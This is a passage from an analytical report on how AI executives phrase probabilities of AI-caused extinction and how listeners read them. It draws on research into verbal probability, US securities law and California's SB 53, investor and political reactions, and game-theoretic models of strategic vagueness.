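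A phrase's directionality, meaning whether it draws attention to an event happening or not happening, is separate from how high a probability it suggests. Teigen (2025) recalls illustrating this with two economic forecasters, one who called it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and one who called it "not quite certain". The second phrase suggests a higher probability, but it draws attention to the chance that the price will not reach $20.

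Researchers test for directionality by asking people to finish a sentence. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, gave 301 UK residents one of four phrases about the probability of a flood, followed by "because". A participant might give a reason to expect a flood (the area is close to the river) or not to expect one (it is far away). In a separate task, participants saw a graph of projected rises in sea level and picked a value the phrase would describe.

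| Phrase | Average probability | Gave a reason against the flood | Picked a rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 19% | 91% | 61% |
| "the likelihood is low" | 18% | 86% | 40% |
| "a small probability" | 15% | 43% | 21% |
| "a small possibility" | 15% | 21% | 23% |

The four averages are so close that the differences could be due to chance, but the reasons people gave were very different. Altman's "very low" is closest to "the likelihood is low", which led 86% of participants to think of reasons why the flood wouldn't happen.

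The last column shows that participants gave "unlikely" a probability of nearly one in five, yet most of them used it for sea levels that none of the projections reached. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes the same pattern with exam results, where people call a grade "improbable" if no student has got it, rather than if only a few have. So a listener might translate "very low" as 10% when a researcher asks for a number, but otherwise take it to mean that the event won't happen.

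Directionality also affects decisions. In an experiment that Teigen describes, participants advised a patient on a new treatment for migraine. Nearly all of them recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean about 30% to 35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

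Although it contains "not", "not zero" is logically the same as "more than 0%", and "more than" phrases tend to draw attention to the event happening. When people were asked why a glacier had an "over 30% chance" of shrinking to half its size, they mostly gave reasons for it to melt, whereas for an "under 50%" chance they mostly gave reasons for the melting to slow down. By analogy, "not zero" should make listeners think of ways that AI could wipe out humanity. If so, two executives who both believed the risk was 1% could leave their audiences with opposite impressions, one by saying "very low" and the other by saying "not zero".

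The choice between a phrase like "unlikely" and one like "a chance" may reflect the conversation more than the speaker's belief. Juanchich and colleagues cite evidence that people more often call a 30% probability "unlikely" when someone has just suggested 50%, and "a chance" when someone has just suggested 10%. In both cases, they are correcting the other person's estimate. An executive may likewise say "not zero" to someone who dismisses the danger and "very low" to someone who seems frightened of it, which is another reason to record the question along with the answer.

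### What listeners infer from "not zero"

"Not zero" literally rules out only 0%, but listeners usually read more into it. They assume that a speaker is trying to be as informative as the conversation requires, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. If a climate scientist predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees", people expect about 1.7 degrees, because a scientist who expected 4 would have named a higher minimum. By the same reasoning, listeners conclude that "not zero" means a probability close to zero, because an executive who believed the risk was 20% would have said "at least 10%" or "substantial".

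This is a prediction without a direct test in Teigen's review, which describes no experiment on "non-zero" and notes that estimates with only one limit "have rarely been explored". The headline that turned Hubinger's ">10%" into "10%" treated the minimum as the estimate, which hints that people do reason this way.

The inference assumes that the speaker has a more exact belief and is willing to share it. Ibrahim denied the first assumption. Anyone who suspects an executive of strategic vagueness doubts the second, so they can infer almost nothing about the size of the risk from "not zero".

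Listeners usually take "Some people liked the film" to imply that not everyone did. *Believing What You're Told* (Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues, 2018) discusses earlier experiments suggesting that people are less likely to make this inference from an unwelcome remark, such as "Some people hated your speech", because the speaker may be sparing their feelings. The paper separates understanding what a speaker means from deciding whether to believe it. Someone could understand that an executive who says "not zero" means to suggest a tiny risk, and still suspect that the executive privately thinks it is larger.

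A phrase that gives only an upper or lower limit also suggests whether to see the risk as high or low. "More than 10%" and "less than 20%" are both true of a 15% risk, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance.

### How people read a range

A range such as Amodei's 10–25% leaves listeners much less to interpret. According to Teigen, people often treat all the values inside a range as equally likely. They also treat its ends as firm, counting an outcome exactly on the boundary as correctly predicted but not one just outside it. On this evidence, a typical listener would hear 10–25% as about 17.5% and would take it to exclude 9% and 26%.

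Most of that research concerns ranges of quantities, such as centimetres of sea-level rise. Unlike a range of probabilities for a single event, these can eventually be checked against the true value. People in these studies found wide ranges less informative than narrow ones but more certain to be correct. Shear's 5–50% therefore seems both vaguer and safer than Amodei's range, though how this affects trust in the speaker is a separate question.

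Printed numbers don't completely settle a phrase's meaning either. In the 2009 IPCC experiment, 41% of best estimates fell outside the official ranges when the sentence included them, down from 53% when it didn't. The share inside the range was higher in Wintle and colleagues' study, at 82%, possibly because the intelligence agencies' ranges have two ends and don't overlap. Both experiments printed the numbers alongside a phrase, which may have pulled some answers away from them, so a range on its own might work better.

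Even an exact figure can feel larger or smaller depending on the context. In one experiment in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave people an expert's forecast that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. People described the risk in stronger words, and later remembered the number as higher, if they thought the traveller was going to Calcutta rather than Honolulu. A listener who finds AI takeover easy to imagine may likewise remember a forecast of 10–25% as higher than a listener who finds the idea absurd.

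### Severity and tact

Extinction is about as severe as an outcome can be, and severity changes the probability people assign to a phrase, though the direction of the effect varies between experiments. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when describing different medical conditions with the same words, such as "slight chance". At first people gave lower numbers for serious conditions such as skin cancer than for warts, apparently because they assumed that serious conditions were rarer. When people were told that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity up to a point, then fell for conditions that could kill.

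Patt and Schrag summarise that experiment in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* and report one of their own, with 152 science students in Boston. Some students played a weather presenter who had to put a 10% chance into words. They chose stronger words for a devastating hurricane than for a few snow flurries. Others played viewers, who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and estimated its probability. Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag conclude that speakers exaggerate the probability of disasters and that listeners expect this and correct for it. The viewers may also have given the hurricane a lower probability simply because they thought a hurricane in Boston was rarer than September snow.

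Professional forecasters show a similar tendency when they state likelihoods. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, weather forecasters in Southeast Asia who judged an impact more severe tended to put it in a higher category of likelihood.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, found that people gave higher estimates for a more severe condition, and suggested that this was because they took the doctor's vague wording as tact. They asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" go deaf soon, or "possibly" suffer from insomnia, which is about equally common there. On average, participants judged that "possibly" best matched a probability of 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia. Asked why the doctor had said "possibly", 60% of participants thought the doctor was breaking the news tactfully in the case of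 deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia.

This difference in perceived motive explained the results well. Participants who thought the doctor was being tactful put the probability at more than 70% for either condition, while those who thought the doctor was uncertain put it at about 55%. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was uncertain in both cases, the gap between deafness and insomnia disappeared. Severity seems to have raised the estimates by making people suspect that the doctor was softening the truth.

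An AI executive who discusses extinction is also delivering unwelcome news. Coxon accuses executives of sounding calmer in the press than in private, which implies that the public should hear their phrases as tact. Anyone who believes him should take "not zero" to mean a higher probability than they did before. Someone who thinks executives exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful will instead lower the number, as the students in Boston did. Executives may also soften a forecast to protect the company, whereas doctors soften a diagnosis mostly to spare the patient.

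### Three answers and two listeners

Together, these studies suggest an interval of readings for each of three common answers. The intervals are judgments about what the evidence makes plausible, and their endpoints are approximate.

| Answer | Literal meaning | Plausible readings | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very low" | no fixed limits | practically zero to about 30% | "the likelihood is low" averaged 18%, and one standard deviation either side runs from 7% to 29%; students and doctors put "low risk" at 5–10%; many people use "unlikely" for things that won't happen |
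| "not zero" | anything above 0% | just above zero to about 40%, or more if the listener hears tact | indirect only: Kent's account of the everyday meaning of "possible", research on "at least" and the French study of "possibly" |
| "10–25%" | 10% to 25% | mostly 10% to 25%, centred on about 17.5% | research on ranges and on phrases with numbers beside them |

Suppose a fund manager hears "very low" as 1% and "not zero" as 2%, while a senator hears them as 10% and 20%, all well within the intervals. Both hear "10–25%" as 17.5%. If they discussed Altman's and Ibrahim's answers, they could agree that the risk is very low but not zero without noticing that the senator's number for each phrase was ten times the fund manager's.

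They would also disagree about the industry. Of the three answers, they interpret only Amodei's range the same way. The fund manager thinks Amodei's estimate is more than 17 times Altman's, and sees one alarmist among sensible people. The senator thinks it is less than twice Altman's and slightly below Ibrahim's, so the companies seem to agree that the danger is considerable. Both ignore that Amodei was describing a broader event than extinction.

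### From the laboratory to extinction

The experiments may overstate the probabilities people attach to these phrases when the subject is extinction, partly because a listener who takes "very low" to mean one in ten thousand could hardly have said so on the response scales. Participants in the 2009 IPCC study answered by moving a cursor along an 11.5-centimetre slider, on which 1% took up just over a millimetre and "one in a million" was impossible to select. Bonnefon and Villejoubert's lowest option was 10%, and Patt and Schrag's was "less than 1%".

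The events were also more familiar. People adjust a phrase to what they know about how often the event happens, so they take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* found this even among professional weather forecasters judging medical examples. Extinction has no such rate, so listeners presumably interpret "not zero" mostly according to what they already believed about AI. Studies of climate forecasts give this limited support. The 2009 experiment found no consistent link between people's attitudes to climate change and their readings of the phrases, although later work by the same group did find one.

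A vague description of the event may add to the problem. In the 2009 experiment, readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suggest that the looser description may have been responsible, though they acknowledge that the sentences differed in other ways. The phrase "really, really badly" describes an event much more loosely than either sentence did.

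The speakers in these studies were mostly doctors, forecasters and scientists, with no obvious stake in how worried the audience became. The participants were also asked for a number, which people who watch a short clip of Altman on Capitol Hill are not. Patt and Schrag note that people tend to treat a very small risk either as impossible or as something to prevent, with little in between. Many of those viewers may have just decided whether to worry, without ever turning "very low" into a probability.

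## Who could penalise a precise answer

When Altman told a reporter on Capitol Hill that the odds of extinction were "very low", he was also speaking to OpenAI's future shareholders, its safety researchers, members of Congress and the lawyers of anyone who might sue. Each can punish an answer it dislikes, by selling shares, resigning, passing a law or going to court. A speaker's safe band is the set of answers that no audience important to that speaker would punish. Some audiences are surprisingly tolerant of alarming numbers.

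### Investors

Investors may be less put off by a stated 25% chance of catastrophe than an executive might expect. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), published two days after Hubinger's post, reported that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating firm S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help, since companies and governments that fear powerful AI will buy more AI to defend themselves.

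This indifference makes some financial sense. A 10% chance that AI destroys everything of value lowers the expected value of shares, bonds and houses alike by a tenth, so it gives investors no reason to sell Anthropic and buy something else. They do have a reason to sell if there is a 10% chance that an accident bankrupts Anthropic, because that lowers the expected value of Anthropic alone. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios he worried far more about operational and security failures than about the end of humanity. Investors may therefore penalise an executive less for giving a frightening probability of extinction than for giving a modest probability of an accident next year.

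Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) was a rough test of whether investors would penalise a precise answer. Amodei's 10–25% estimate had been public for three years. In September, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) reported that the company was still likely to list that year. It raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It might have raised more without the talk of doom, but the talk clearly didn't keep buyers away.

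Some investors worried about how politicians would react to a high number. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that they feared doom talk would prompt the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting their own.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Before an IPO, a US company must file a Form S-1 registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and describe in it the risks that could cost investors money. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

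Anthropic warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the warning concerned systems that developers build and run without enough safeguards, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also admitted the concern exists even "within our organization" and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

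None of these reports mentions a probability in the filing, though every story would surely have led with one. Nolan put Amodei's 10–25% next to the warning and presented it as the chief executive's own number. The phrase "within our organization" refers to people like Hubinger without giving his figure.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He concluded that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. The discussion is indeed brief, but the motive is his inference. Ordinary drafting habits would also explain why the filing gives no probability of catastrophe, because companies seldom attach probabilities to any of their risk factors.

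There are few similar prospectuses to compare with Anthropic's. SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, went public earlier in the year. By Ortutay's count, its prospectus devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors, compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's. Page counts don't show how frankly either company wrote about AI. OpenAI had not published a prospectus when Altman told Shontell in September that an IPO would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen until 2027.

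### Opinions and forecasts in securities law

Suppose Anthropic had written, "We believe the probability of an AI catastrophe is very low." Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers who lost money sue a company over an untrue or misleading statement of material fact in its registration statement, even if nobody meant to deceive them. But a probability is an opinion, and the Supreme Court set out in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) how Section 11 applies to opinions.

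Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The US government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states, so an executive who privately puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% can't safely sign a statement that calls it "very low". A company can also be liable if the opinion contains a false fact, as in "very low, because we monitor every training run" when some runs go unmonitored. And it can be liable for leaving out facts about the opinion's basis that investors need to avoid being misled. The Court gave the example of a company that says its conduct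 is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

An AI company that wanted to sound reassuring would have the most trouble with omissions. The Court allowed firms to leave out minor dissent, such as one junior lawyer's doubts about a conclusion that six senior colleagues had approved. But Hubinger leads a team, and *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Before the filing, a commentary on the website The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, a serving research leader would be on record contradicting it. It added that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial, so lawyers could argue either that extinction is the most material risk factor ever filed or that it is a category error.

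Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a suit over a company's forward-looking statement, such as a forecast, if the company identified it as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings with it, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This safe harbour doesn't cover statements made in connection with an IPO. Amodei made his September statements after Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft registration statement, and before its shares began trading on 19 November.

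The exclusion probably matters less than it seems. Congress defined forward-looking statements to cover such things as revenue projections, management's plans and future economic performance, and a chance of human extinction doesn't fit easily among them. Judges have also developed a similar protection, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which companies can use in an IPO.

Executives mostly give their probabilities in interviews, which Section 11 doesn't normally cover. Investors would have to sue under the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, and show that the speaker lied or was reckless, that the statement was material, and that it caused their loss. A statement is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, so the indifference Axios found would help the executive. Courts also dismiss claims about remarks too vague for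 anyone to rely on, which they call puffery. "Very low" has a fair chance of counting as puffery, much more than "below 0.1%, according to our safety team", so an executive has a legal reason to prefer the vaguer answer whatever the size of the risk.

An interview during an offering is also risky because the SEC may treat it as an attempt to sell shares outside the prospectus. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google added the full text to its registration statement. Similar caution could explain why Amodei gave no number in his September statements. But nobody has reported that lawyers advised him to avoid one, and Bloomberg published his 10–25% estimate after the draft was submitted.

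### A stated number as evidence

People hurt in an AI disaster would sue over the injury itself, and a stated probability might help them. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L), or B < PL. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would have prevented an AI-assisted attack that did $10 billion of damage. If the company had put the chance of such an attack at 10%, the expected loss was $1 billion, and skipping the safeguard looks indefensible. If it had said 0.1%, the expected loss was $10 million, which is less than the safeguard's cost, so the company has a defence.

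Plaintiffs could also use the number to seek punitive damages, which California allows for conscious disregard of other people's safety. Under US rules of evidence, a company's opponents can generally use what its employees said about matters within their jobs, so plaintiffs suing Anthropic might be able to use Hubinger's post even though he wrote "I personally think".

This is all inference about what plaintiffs would do, and a p(doom) would be awkward to use as evidence. It usually covers every AI company and has no deadline, and if the event is extinction, no one would survive to sue. A defendant would argue that a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" doesn't show whether one model would help one attacker. Anthropic's filing is arguably better evidence of knowledge than any percentage, since it described the use of AI to build chemical weapons and systems that cause harm on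 their own.

Silence and understatement can also create liability, because manufacturers can be liable for failing to warn of dangers they know about. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had defrauded the public for decades, partly by denying dangers that their own research had confirmed. By analogy, an executive who says "under 1%" in public and 20% in an email is in a worse legal position than one who says 20% in both.

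An executive who declines to give a reporter a number runs little risk of a shareholder lawsuit, but a company could much more easily be sued for leaving a material danger out of its S-1. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over half-truths but not over pure silence. Section 11 of the Securities Act, which applies to registration statements such as the S-1, also covers the omission of facts that a company was required to disclose.

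### California's rule on statements about catastrophe

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, bars developers of the largest AI models from making "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models or about how the developers manage that risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* and a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) both quote this wording. The rule exempts a statement "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so sincere belief in a baseless number isn't enough.

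Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in the act than in most interviews. The act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Tech Policy Press criticised the threshold as arbitrary and too hard for a whistleblower to prove.

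The act would easily cover extinction caused by an escaped AI but probably not a lasting dictatorship, so it covers only part of what Amodei may mean by "really, really badly". The rule also concerns the developer's own models, whereas Altman was answering a question about AI in general. OpenAI could therefore argue that "very low" was not a claim about its products.

A flat "0%" from the head of a leading AI company would be the riskiest answer under this rule, since it would be hard to call reasonable. A range with an explanation should be safe if the speaker believes it. An executive who refuses to answer makes no claim about risk that could be false. The rule also bans exaggeration, which would matter if a company inflated the danger to make its models sound powerful.

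According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators amended the bill to add the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The whistleblower provisions may worry executives more. In the copy of the text posted by the law firm Sidley, the act covers certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe their company has violated it. An employee who heard an executive say "20%" in a meeting and "practically zero" on television could report both statements to the state's attorney general.

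Readers of the explainer on LessWrong disagreed about whether the rule would make companies say less. One thought companies already had reason to avoid the subject, and another replied that this reason could still get stronger. The exemption should keep the effect small for honest speakers, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer "not zero" to 3%, because the company wouldn't have to defend it.

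### Washington

Politicians have reacted to warnings about AI more harshly than investors have. Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the September extinction warning as a "doom loop". Two weeks later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that President Trump's supporters were trying to cast Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". Trump had already mocked him as a "perfect little angel" that month, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

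Anthropic treated this as a business risk in its filing, writing that its public positions and its executives' statements had drawn "criticism from influential political figures" and might continue to. Stanciuc reports that the possible consequences included investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts, and trouble with employees' visas. The filing is the best documentary evidence that an AI company believes its leaders' words can harm the company.

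The hostility towards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is weak evidence that executives are penalised for stating precise probabilities. The most serious sanction came in February 2026, when Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan attributes that dispute to the company's refusal to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei had been giving probabilities since 2023, and his opponents had plenty of other complaints. He might have met the same hostility if he had only ever said "a serious risk".

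Legislators who favour regulation can make a low or evasive answer awkward. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman a line from his 2015 blog that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. He said that the industry could do the world significant harm only after another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he hadn't named his worst fear. The evasion made for an uncomfortable moment, but if Altman had written "20%" in 2015, Blumenthal would have struggled to interpret it as a forecast about employment.

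### Staff, customers and the press

Low numbers are most likely to offend a company's own safety researchers. Losing them would hurt the company, and Anthropic listed the loss of key staff among its risks. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. A chief executive who announced a 0.1% risk would contradict safety researchers whom rivals would gladly hire.

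A high estimate doesn't win these people's support, however. Amodei had given higher estimates than almost any other executive, yet on the day Anthropic listed, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI. They objected to what the company was building, and a high estimate arguably makes that harder to excuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Vague answers annoy some of the same people. Coxon's complaint about executives who phrase things "to sound sensible" applies more naturally to "not zero" than to 25%.

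There is little evidence that customers would penalise a precise answer. Ortutay notes that Anthropic depends on a few large customers for much of its revenue and attracts businesses by emphasising safety. A draft of the prospectus included a warning that the government's attitude could damage relations with customers and partners, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026). None of this shows a customer leaving because an executive stated a probability of catastrophe, and a bank choosing a chatbot probably cares more about outages and leaks.

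Journalists punish almost any answer, but lightly. TMZ took its headline about Altman from his refusal to answer. An essay in Fortune (2026) criticised Coxon for warning of extinction without enough information to support the warning. Frank answers also invite ridicule, as in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a parody prospectus in which management considers the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission". An executive can survive this coverage, though such ridicule is unwelcome in the week of a share sale.

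### The safe band before a share offering

For a chief executive about to take an AI company public, these reactions suggest roughly the following map.

| Answer | Who would probably object | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "0%" | safety staff, California's attorney general, shareholders' lawyers | inferred from the law and from researchers' public statements |
| "very low" | safety staff; shareholders' lawyers if it appears in the prospectus and senior employees disagree | inferred from *Omnicare* and Marks's remark |
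| "not zero", or "could pose existential risks" | some journalists and critics in Washington | Anthropic used the second wording and raised a record sum |
| 10–25% | Trump's allies; plaintiffs after a disaster | the attacks on Amodei are on record, but their link to the number is inferred, as is the legal risk |
| above 50% | nearly everyone, since the obvious question is why the company carries on | inferred; no chief executive of a leading AI company has seriously said it |
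| refusal | journalists, some safety staff | TMZ's headline; Coxon's accusation |

Executives can safely say anything from "not zero" to a grave warning without a number. Safety staff and the law deter them from going lower, and mostly politicians deter them from going higher. Amodei may be able to go as high as 25%, because investors had years to get used to his estimate and bought the shares anyway. An executive who depends on defence contracts could not go as high, and one with few safety researchers could put the risk lower.

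Apart from Mann's range of 0 to 10%, the executives on record have given almost no estimates between "very low" and 10%, so it is not known whether a chief executive would be penalised for saying 3%.

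## Models of why a speaker stays vague

A chief executive about to sell shares is safer saying "not zero" than 0% or 50%, but fear of a penalty is only one reason to be vague. Economists and political scientists have modelled candidates who dodge questions, central bankers who hint at their plans and managers who say nothing, nearly always without AI in mind. Each model predicts how much a speaker will reveal, given assumptions about what the speaker wants and what listeners know. The models differ on when speakers will be vague and whether vagueness helps them.

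### Two audiences and no safe number

Suppose, for illustration, that investors punish any stated probability above 5% and safety staff punish any below 10%. An executive who says 3% loses the staff's support, one who says 15% loses the investors', and one who says 7% loses both. Any number will lose the support of at least one group, but "not zero" may keep both, because each can fill in a value it accepts. If the investors take it to mean 2% and the staff take it to mean 15%, both will think the executive agrees with them.

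A vague phrase backfires if listeners interpret it as the value they fear. If investors take it to mean 20% and staff take it to mean 1%, both will object, even though the executive has told them almost nothing. This kind of vagueness therefore suits a speaker whom each group already considers an ally.

*Ambiguity in election games* models candidates who similarly use ambiguity to appeal to more voters. The result depends partly on limits to what candidates can lead voters to believe. Amodei faces such a limit because his 10–25% estimate has been public since 2023, so investors are unlikely to take "not zero" from him to mean 1%. Altman has never given a number, so he is less constrained. In the model, when one clear position would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, candidates use ambiguity only if voters' preferences are intense enough.

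Kenneth Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972) treats an ambiguous platform as a lottery over positions, whose appeal depends on how much voters value a compromise. Suppose one voter wants a policy of 0, another wants 10, and a vague candidate seems equally likely to choose either. Each voter values their preferred policy at 10 points and the opposite policy at nothing, so the lottery is worth 5 points to both. They prefer the vague candidate to one who promises a compromise of 5 if they value that compromise at only 2 points, but prefer the clear candidate if they value it at 8. Economists call voters in the second case risk averse, and Shepsle showed that a politician who cares only about winning would never choose ambiguity when facing them.

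Investors and safety staff seem more like the voters who dislike compromise. An investor either sells the shares or keeps them, and a safety employee either resigns or stays, so an answer of 7% that nearly satisfies both groups is worth little to either.

Alesina and Cukierman (1987), in *The Politics of Ambiguity*, found that some politicians gain from ambiguity even when voters are mildly risk averse. In their model, the incumbent wants to stay in office but also has its own policy goals. Voters infer those goals from the results of its policies, which depend partly on luck. If the results revealed its goals exactly, acting moderate would not mislead voters, so the incumbent would do what it preferred. With some noise in the results, it can improve its chances of re-election by acting more moderately than it would like. But the noise also reduces its control over the results. When the noise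 affects only what voters hear about its goals, the incumbent keeps that control and has a stronger incentive to be ambiguous.

An executive's vague answer is noise of this cheaper sort, because the company can slow down or speed up without contradicting it.

### What a biased speaker can credibly say

Even an executive with a single audience may have to be vague, because listeners won't believe a precise answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something that a listener needs to know, and whose interests are close to the listener's but not identical. The speaker faces no direct penalty for making any statement, and the listener can't verify it. The paper proves that the speaker can convey only which of several intervals the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori,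 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof and supplies a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

Precise statements fail because the speaker and the listeners can anticipate each other. Suppose an executive wants listeners to believe the risk is 5 points lower than the executive thinks it is. If listeners took numbers at face value, an executive who believed 40% would say 35%. Listeners who know this add 5 points to whatever they hear, so the executive says 30%. Listeners then add 10 points, and so on. Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, describes the same spiral between a bank regulator and a bank that wants to take more risk than the regulator would like.

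Broad categories stop the spiral because they make small lies impossible. The standard example assumes that the speaker's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between what listeners believe and what that side wants them to believe. Listeners who learn only that the estimate lies in some interval take the midpoint as their best guess. The speaker wants their guess to be lower than the true estimate by an amount *b*, called the bias.

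The speaker must have no reason to pick the wrong interval, so an executive whose estimate sits exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If the boundary is *a*, the interval below it has width *L* and the interval above it has width *R*, listeners will believe either *a* − *L*/2 or *a* + *R*/2. The executive wants them to believe *a* − *b*. The two beliefs are equally far from that target when *L*/2 − *b* = *R*/2 + *b*, which gives *R* = *L* − 4*b*. Each interval is therefore narrower than the one below it by four times the bias.

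With a bias *b* of 0.05, each interval is 0.2 narrower than the one before. The widths of three intervals, *w*, *w* − 0.2 and *w* − 0.4, must add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.53. Four intervals can't fit, because the last would have a width of −0.05. In general, *N* intervals fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

| Message | Speaker's estimate | What listeners believe |
|---|---|---|
| "low" | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
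| "medium" | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "high" | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

An executive whose estimate is 0.60 would like listeners to believe 0.55. Saying "low" would make them believe 0.27, much lower than the executive wants, so the executive truthfully says "medium".

"Low" covers the widest range of probabilities because a speaker who wants the danger to look smaller is tempted to overuse it, and listeners will believe it only if it commits the speaker to very little. An executive who says "high" is speaking against their own interest and can be more exact. If executives instead want the danger to look bigger, as people who suspect them of hype believe, the intervals flip to 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47 and 0.47–1, and "high" becomes the vaguest message.

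Few people would call an estimate of 50% "low", but the boundaries depend on the range listeners consider possible. If they expect any executive's estimate to lie between 0% and 20%, and the bias is one percentage point, "low" covers everything up to about 10.7%, which is not far from how people interpret such phrases in experiments.

As the speaker's bias grows, fewer messages are credible. Above about 0.083 only two are, and from 0.25 upwards none is. Even with a small bias, there is always a "babbling equilibrium", in which listeners ignore the speaker, who therefore has no reason to say anything informative. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that speaker and listener both prefer the more informative outcomes in this worked case.

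The executive doesn't benefit from the vagueness either. Averaged over all possible estimates, listeners' beliefs equal the true average of 0.5, so vagueness doesn't lower the perceived risk overall. The speaker's average loss is more than seven times what it would be if listeners could see the estimate. An executive in this position would welcome a way to make precise numbers believable, such as a law that punished insincere ones. California's rule on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might therefore encourage precision. But for an executive caught between investors and staff, the same rule would be another reason to stay vague and say "not zero".

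### Central banks and their ranges

Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, applied this reasoning to the US Federal Reserve. The Fed would like to influence what people expect and then pursue a different policy later, so nobody should believe a precise announcement of its goals. It can still communicate by giving ranges that contain its goals. An AI company has a similar problem if it wants to keep the public calm now but be free to build riskier systems later.

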